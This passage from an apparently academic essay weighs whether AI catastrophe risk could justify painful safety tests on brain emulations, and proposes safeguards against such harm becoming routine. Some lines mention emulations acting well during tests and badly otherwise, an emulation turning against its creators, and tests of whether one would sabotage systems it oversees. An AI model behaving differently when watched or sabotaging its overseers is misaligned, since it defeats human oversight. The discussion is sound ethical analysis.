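Bradley and Saad add that consent must be informed, which is incompatible with the deception that safety tests require. Some psychological experiments partly avoid this problem by asking volunteers to agree in general terms that they may be misled, then telling them the truth afterwards. An emulation could give the same agreement before a test, but it would have no reason to ask to leave the experiment while it believed it had escaped from the laboratory.

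### Time, pauses and necessity

If catastrophe is close, human emulation will probably come too late to prevent it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom an estimate of about a 50 per cent chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Bradley and Saad cite, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI has advanced quickly since that survey came out in 2024, so machines may reach that point sooner. Both forecasts are very uncertain, but together they put emulation 17 years after the AI it is supposed to make safe.

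Some people expect much faster progress. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes Eon Systems, which says it has connected a fly emulation to a virtual body. The company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. It had not released the part that connects the brain to the body, so outsiders could not check that part.

AI might speed up work on brain emulation by automating the scanning and mapping of brains. But an AI system that could deliver a human emulation within a few years would probably be powerful enough to be dangerous itself. It might also be able to do much of the safety research people wanted the emulation for.

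If catastrophe is far off, researchers have time to try less harmful methods first. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend detailed work on worms, young zebrafish and flies to learn which biological features an emulation needs. This would remove many of the crudest errors before anyone emulated a person, though it would not answer every question about human minds and could harm animals. A laboratory that skipped this work could not honestly say that harming human emulations was its only option.

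Another way to lower the risk is to develop AI more slowly. Bradley and Saad suggest a worldwide moratorium on AI systems and emulations more advanced than today's until there is an adequate plan for both safety and ethical treatment. They admit that the chance to impose a moratorium may not last, and that the idea may already be unrealistic. A narrower ban could cover only systems that combine dangerous abilities with signs of consciousness.

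In July 2026, the public appeal "Pacing the Frontier" called for AI development to slow down. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also called for a slowdown that September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. President Donald Trump refused to slow down, and the Associated Press reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

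The president's refusal makes a slowdown less likely but does not make harmful research on emulations necessary. A government that could slow AI but chooses not to still has an alternative, even if it dislikes it. The same is true of a company that builds dangerous AI and wants to harm emulated subjects to make it safer. Many legal systems rightly restrict the necessity defence for people who caused the emergency. An independent laboratory with no influence over governments or AI companies has a better claim, because it cannot slow AI down. It would still have to show that its trials would help more than the other safety research it could do.

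### When the stakes have no limit

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes a case that tests how far enormous stakes can justify harm. The head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The man has a one in a million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. The president could remove the threat by killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

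The attack makes no sense if we count only people alive today. A one in a million chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 8,000, and Germany has more than 80 million inhabitants. But Bostrom has estimated that if humanity survives, at least 10¹⁶ people (ten thousand trillion) could live on Earth. A one in a million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 billion lives. On that calculation, the president should attack even if the lunatic's chance of success were only one in 100 million.

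Häggström takes the risk of human extinction very seriously, and he offers the case as a warning against using such arithmetic as a literal guide to policy. Almost everyone who might be killed in it is innocent, as Emma is. As with the ticking bomb, higher stakes can make up for weaker evidence, but the number of lives at stake in extinction has no obvious limit, so the calculation can justify harm even when the evidence is almost worthless.

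A defender of harmful emulation research can reply that AI catastrophe is much more likely than one in a million. In the survey of AI researchers mentioned above, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. That is a good reason to spend heavily on preventing it. But the chance of catastrophe is different from the chance that harming a particular subject will prevent it. Suppose a research programme would lower the risk by one percentage point through 10,000 harmful trials that contribute equally. Each trial then lowers it by one in a million, the same probability as in Häggström's case. If we count future people, each trial saves an expected 10 billion lives, so a researcher could justify almost anything he did to the subject.

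Someone who rejects this result has to limit the calculation in some way. He could ignore probabilities below some small threshold, but then a laboratory could bundle its trials into one large programme to exceed it. He could give less weight to people who may never exist, but that makes extinction seem little worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. Or he could hold that nobody may do certain things to an innocent person, whatever the numbers. He then has to say whether he would keep to this even if the danger were certain, as Fried does in accepting that the bomb will go off.

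The calculation can also go wrong on its own terms, because emulation research might increase the danger. Feygin and colleagues expect an emulated person to become far more intelligent than any human and fear that it might turn against its creators. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that progress towards emulation could help people build AI that borrows from the brain without faithfully copying it, which might be less safe than either emulation or ordinary AI. Larger stakes give more weight to these dangers as well as to the possible benefits. If a programme is as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, whether eight billion lives are at stake or ten thousand trillion.

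## Whether harm to emulated subjects would become routine

Someone might accept the argument from AI catastrophe for one harmful trial and still want the harm to stop there. There is a precedent for this in interrogation, where Daschner ordered a single threat and no practice grew out of it. Laboratory research has no equivalent, because a single run of an experiment may be a fluke and shows very little, so researchers plan from the start to repeat it and compare the results. They already have staff, equipment and a budget before anyone asks for permission to hurt a subject.

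Researchers in an emulation laboratory would therefore expect painful trials and assign staff to them from the first day. Whether the trials also became routine would depend on whether the researchers had to show, before each new one, that the reasons for the first still applied.

Some scientists already see no need for limits of this kind. In a 2024 study that Bradley and Saad mention, Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. They remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on living patients, have no limitations. Their simulation very probably felt nothing, but people who get used to working this way may not notice when a later model can suffer. But medical researchers also have habits of restraint that an emulation laboratory could adopt, such as written protocols and rules for stopping a trial early.

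### What would make the slide easier

Each approved case tends to become the benchmark for the next, and this would happen more easily in a laboratory. An interrogator who cites an earlier case has to argue that the new captive resembles the old one, whereas a researcher with a second copy of the same emulation can truthfully say that the subject and the pain will be identical. Researchers usually learn less from the tenth trial than from the first, but a review board that compares only the subjects may overlook this. Small escalations would also attract less opposition than usual, because nobody outside the laboratory would see someone change a number in a settings file.

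Cost would do little to slow the researchers. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would take far more computing power to develop than to run. The CIA needed guards, aircraft and cooperative foreign governments to hold 119 prisoners, whereas a laboratory could run 119 copies of an emulation by renting more hardware.

The Israeli and American practices shrank after outsiders learned about them, partly from prisoners and their lawyers. Harm to an emulated subject might leave no witness. In the story of Emma, the company regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, so that she cannot plan against it. A subject restored to an earlier state also cannot complain about what happened after that state was saved. Deleting a subject leaves no body that someone would have to account for.

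A laboratory would have better reasons for secrecy than the CIA had. Emulations that knew how researchers tested them could behave well during tests and badly at other times, and published methods might help a careless rival. These are reasons to hide the design of the tests, but not to hide how many subjects the laboratory hurts, for how long, or what it learns from them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that anyone could easily keep a whole programme secret, since it would need many staff and resources. He suggests that outsiders might find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use.

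The pressure to extend a practice to new purposes would also be much stronger. Few people besides interrogators have a use for interrogation methods, but anyone who sells emulations could use a method that makes them obedient. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, warns that suffering could become commercially attractive. A system that suffers whenever it fails at any task, and cannot switch that suffering off, has a reliable motive to learn and may learn faster. A company could then have reason to keep using pain after the danger that first excused it had passed. Emma's makers let consumers use her while still testing her, and later prepare special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

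People who have taken part in a harmful practice find it hard to condemn, but on this point the comparison between interrogators and researchers who use emulated subjects is less clear. An interrogator knows that his captive can feel pain, while a researcher can go on believing that her subject is only software, and perhaps no experiment will ever force her to change her mind. That belief makes it easier for her to continue, but it may also make it easier to stop, because she can switch to a milder method without admitting to a crime.

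### What would make it easier to stop

A computer can automatically log every run of an emulation, including what the researchers did, how long the run lasted and who ordered it. The CIA had no such log at COBALT. A complete log would let an outsider check whether researchers were still using an exception for its original purpose. But records alone do not protect anyone. Physicians for Human Rights argued that the CIA used its medical monitoring of prisoners to refine what it did to them.

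Researchers can also pause a subject. No time passes for a paused emulation, so a board could take a month to decide whether to continue a painful trial without leaving the subject waiting in fear. An interrogator who stops to consult someone uses up time before the bomb explodes, but no single trial in a research programme has such a deadline, and researchers who stop one that is going badly usually lose only some data.

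People who count expected lives may not accept this. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in any given year, and that a finished research programme would halve that risk. With eight billion people alive, delaying the programme by a week would lead to about 770,000 more deaths on average. A director could use that number to argue against any pause, even one to check whether a subject was in agony. But stopping one trial rarely delays a whole programme, since the researchers can work on something else. The director would have to show that pausing this particular trial would delay the whole programme.

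### An illustration in four steps

The following invented case illustrates one way a laboratory could gradually come to treat an exception as routine. It does not indicate how likely that is.

A laboratory has emulated a volunteer and wants to know whether he would break a promise to his overseers under severe pain. The answer matters because an enemy might torture an emulation to make it sabotage the systems it looks after. A rival company is about to release a dangerous AI system, and the laboratory's directors believe the emulation could help contain it. An ethics board approves one painful ten-minute trial on one copy who has agreed to it.

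The copy keeps his promise. The researchers say that one result proves nothing and ask for 200 more trials. The board agrees because each copy will be the same man and will have given the same consent, and none will be in pain for longer than the first was.

Engineers then keep improving the emulation, and any change might affect how it responds to pain. They produce fifty versions a year and want to run 200 trials on each. The board tires of reading nearly identical applications and approves the test for all future versions.

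Eventually the laboratory sells emulations to other companies, which adapt them for different jobs. The pain test is part of the software that prepares each adapted copy, and it runs unless the customer switches it off. By then the authorities have shut down the rival's dangerous system.

| Step | Painful trials | Total time in pain | Who decides on each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single trial | 1 | 10 minutes | The board |
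| A full experiment | 200 | 33 hours | The board, once for all 200 |
| A standard test | 10,000 a year | 69 days each year | The researchers |
| A default setting | 1 million a year | 19 years each year | Nobody, unless a customer switches it off |

The board could hardly refuse the 200 trials without admitting that the first was useless on its own. It should have asked at the start how many trials the researchers would need, and approved or rejected them together. Harm starts to become routine when the test becomes standard, because the researchers no longer have to show that the danger remains or that they need the result. Pain is then the default, and anyone who objects to it has to justify switching it off.

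Nobody in this story lies, and several people could have stopped the harm from becoming routine. A board member, for example, might have asked what the 200 trials had shown before approving thousands more. The laboratory had little left to learn if nearly all the copies had kept their promise, and if many had broken it, the engineers needed a different design more than another test.

### Exceptional measures against extinction

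Fear of extinction could make each of these steps easier to defend. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that people who study threats to humanity's survival could unintentionally add to the danger. Both worked at research centres in the field they were criticizing. Governments have often used security threats to justify emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp think a larger fear can be used to justify stronger powers, so measures against human extinction could be extreme.

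Cremer and Kemp's best historical example is nuclear weapons. Because war might begin without warning, the United States gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, and it made its armed forces and intelligence agencies more secretive than ever before. Cremer and Kemp think these changes made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters when the government used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the severity of the disaster. This evidence is weaker, because badly prepared governments may both lose more people and rely more on emergency powers.

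Cremer and Kemp are especially worried about recommendations based on thought experiments. In 2019 Bostrom considered what governments should do if a new invention made it easy for almost anyone to build a weapon of mass destruction. He discussed constant surveillance of everybody, perhaps through wearable cameras and microphones. Officers could send police or drones to stop an attack before it happened. His defenders can say he was only exploring a hypothetical case. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published the paper in a policy journal, listed its policy implications, and promoted it to a wide audience.

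A serious reply is that refusing all such measures is also dangerous. If anyone could destroy a city from a garage, a government that ruled out intrusive surveillance would probably lose a city. According to Cremer and Kemp, the philosopher Toby Ord also argues that if humanity stopped developing technology, a natural disaster would eventually destroy it. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody has shown that we would need new technology to protect ourselves. Ord estimates that the chance of a natural hazard wiping out humanity in the next century is at most about 1 in 2,000, while the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause is 1 in 6.

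Cremer and Kemp are open to some exceptional measures. They want governments to consider bans and moratoria on dangerous technologies, and enforcing these might be intrusive. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about which measures to take and who should approve them. They would put risky proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, and they expect voters to reject measures that might kill much of the electorate. But emulated subjects do not vote, and citizens might readily approve harms that they could never suffer themselves. Someone would therefore have to represent the subjects for this democratic check to protect them.

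### A promise that competition loosened

Competition can weaken a rule a company has set for itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would be less able to do safety research. The new policy relies instead on plans for improving safety and reports on the risks.

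The revision concerned the danger that AI poses to people, not harm to minds in a laboratory, and it resembles the emulation case only in the appeal to a less scrupulous rival. Anthropic may also have been right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But the revision shows that a company can abandon a voluntary rule it thinks has become too burdensome. A promise not to hurt emulated subjects might be easier to drop, because subjects inside a laboratory cannot protest when a company lowers its standards, as the people who benefit from safer AI can.

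### Safeguards and what each would prevent

Organizations can evade a ban by narrowing what it covers, as Bybee did with the definition of torture. A laboratory could do the same by calling its subjects software. Sandberg's principle of analogy, quoted in BioEdge, is meant to prevent this. It holds that researchers should assume any emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain.

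Under this rule an emulated mouse gets only the protection that laboratories give real mice, which is often poor. Chomanski points out that the main American law on animal welfare excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. A human emulation would get much more protection, since nobody may torture a human being for research. But Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation could volunteer for a very painful or fatal experiment if researchers then replaced it with a backup. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, though he notes that ideas about acceptable suffering have changed. A laboratory looking for an exception would probably begin with such a volunteer.

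Metzinger would ban the first trial so that it could not become a precedent. He proposes a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Nobody yet has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to machines, so nobody can calculate the risk of creating suffering on an enormous scale. He thinks taking such a risk is unethical. Meanwhile scientists would study what suffering is, and their findings could lead governments to end the moratorium early, extend it or replace it with more precise limits.

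He has already proposed four conditions that he considers necessary for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that it wants to end, and experience those states as real, without being able to recognize them as representations. If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering by making sure that a system fails any one of these conditions. This might help people who design other kinds of AI. It would be less useful for human emulation, because a faithful copy of a human mind would meet all four, and a copy that did not might no longer show how a human would behave.

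The moratorium would be fairly easy to apply to human emulation, since anyone who runs a detailed copy of a human brain knows it might be conscious. But if people thought an AI catastrophe was close and that emulations could prevent it, they would demand an exemption, and the moratorium would be hard to keep in force. Chomanski fears that a complete ban would encourage a black market. Metzinger himself recognizes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

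Chomanski thinks that whether it is permissible to create such vulnerable beings depends largely on whether we can expect others to abuse their power over them. He considers monitoring, punishment and laboratory licences, but he expects the officials who run these systems to be as self-interested as the researchers. Companies might also capture the licensing body. Several studies have found that investigations by child protection services do not improve children's wellbeing, and there are no workable criteria for judging how well review boards protect people in medical research.

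He therefore prefers competition. Emulations with an income could pay a protection agency or choose which country to belong to, and leave either one if it treated them badly. This might work for an emulation with a job, but a subject in a closed laboratory has no money and no way to leave, and researchers could erase its memory of having hired anyone. Chomanski suggests a better arrangement for volunteers who survive as their emulations. They could sign a contract with an agency before the scan, and the agency would still know about them after the laboratory had reset them.

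An expiry date makes researchers justify a practice again instead of leaving critics to argue against it. In an emulation laboratory, however, a calendar date could allow far too much, because at the speed of Emma's tests, a one-year permit would cover more than five million years of a subject's life. A permit should therefore limit the number of trials and the total time that subjects experience. When the permit ran out, the researchers would have to apply again and show what they had learned.

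To deal with secrecy and missing witnesses, a laboratory needs inspectors it does not employ. They would need a copy of the log that the laboratory could not alter, and the power to delay the deletion of any subject. They could then wake randomly chosen paused copies and ask them what had happened. They could also publish the number of trials and the hours of pain without revealing how the tests worked. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, has suggested encrypting emulations or running them on tamper-resistant hardware, which might also make it harder to run unlogged copies. Chomanski replies that ordinary, fallible people would still have to enforce the rules. Israel's inspection of complaints against interrogators supports his point, since it led to no charges.

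Personal liability would give researchers a reason to ask whether an experiment is still necessary, instead of relying on a review board's approval. They have little reason to ask if the board's decision protects them as completely as a torture warrant would protect an interrogator. A law could instead let a court try the people who ordered the experiment, even if the board had approved it. They would find it hard to plead necessity, at least as the Israeli Supreme Court understood the defence in 1999, because a protocol that took months to write is not an improvised response to an unforeseen event.

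Someone would have to bring the case, and the victim might no longer exist. For emulated animals, Chomanski proposes that other people could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, and a legislature could extend this to deleted human emulations. He admits that his proposal would give the people suing a financial interest in finding abuse, and even in abuse taking place. They would also need evidence, which the laboratory would usually control, so a court could treat a missing log as evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping it.
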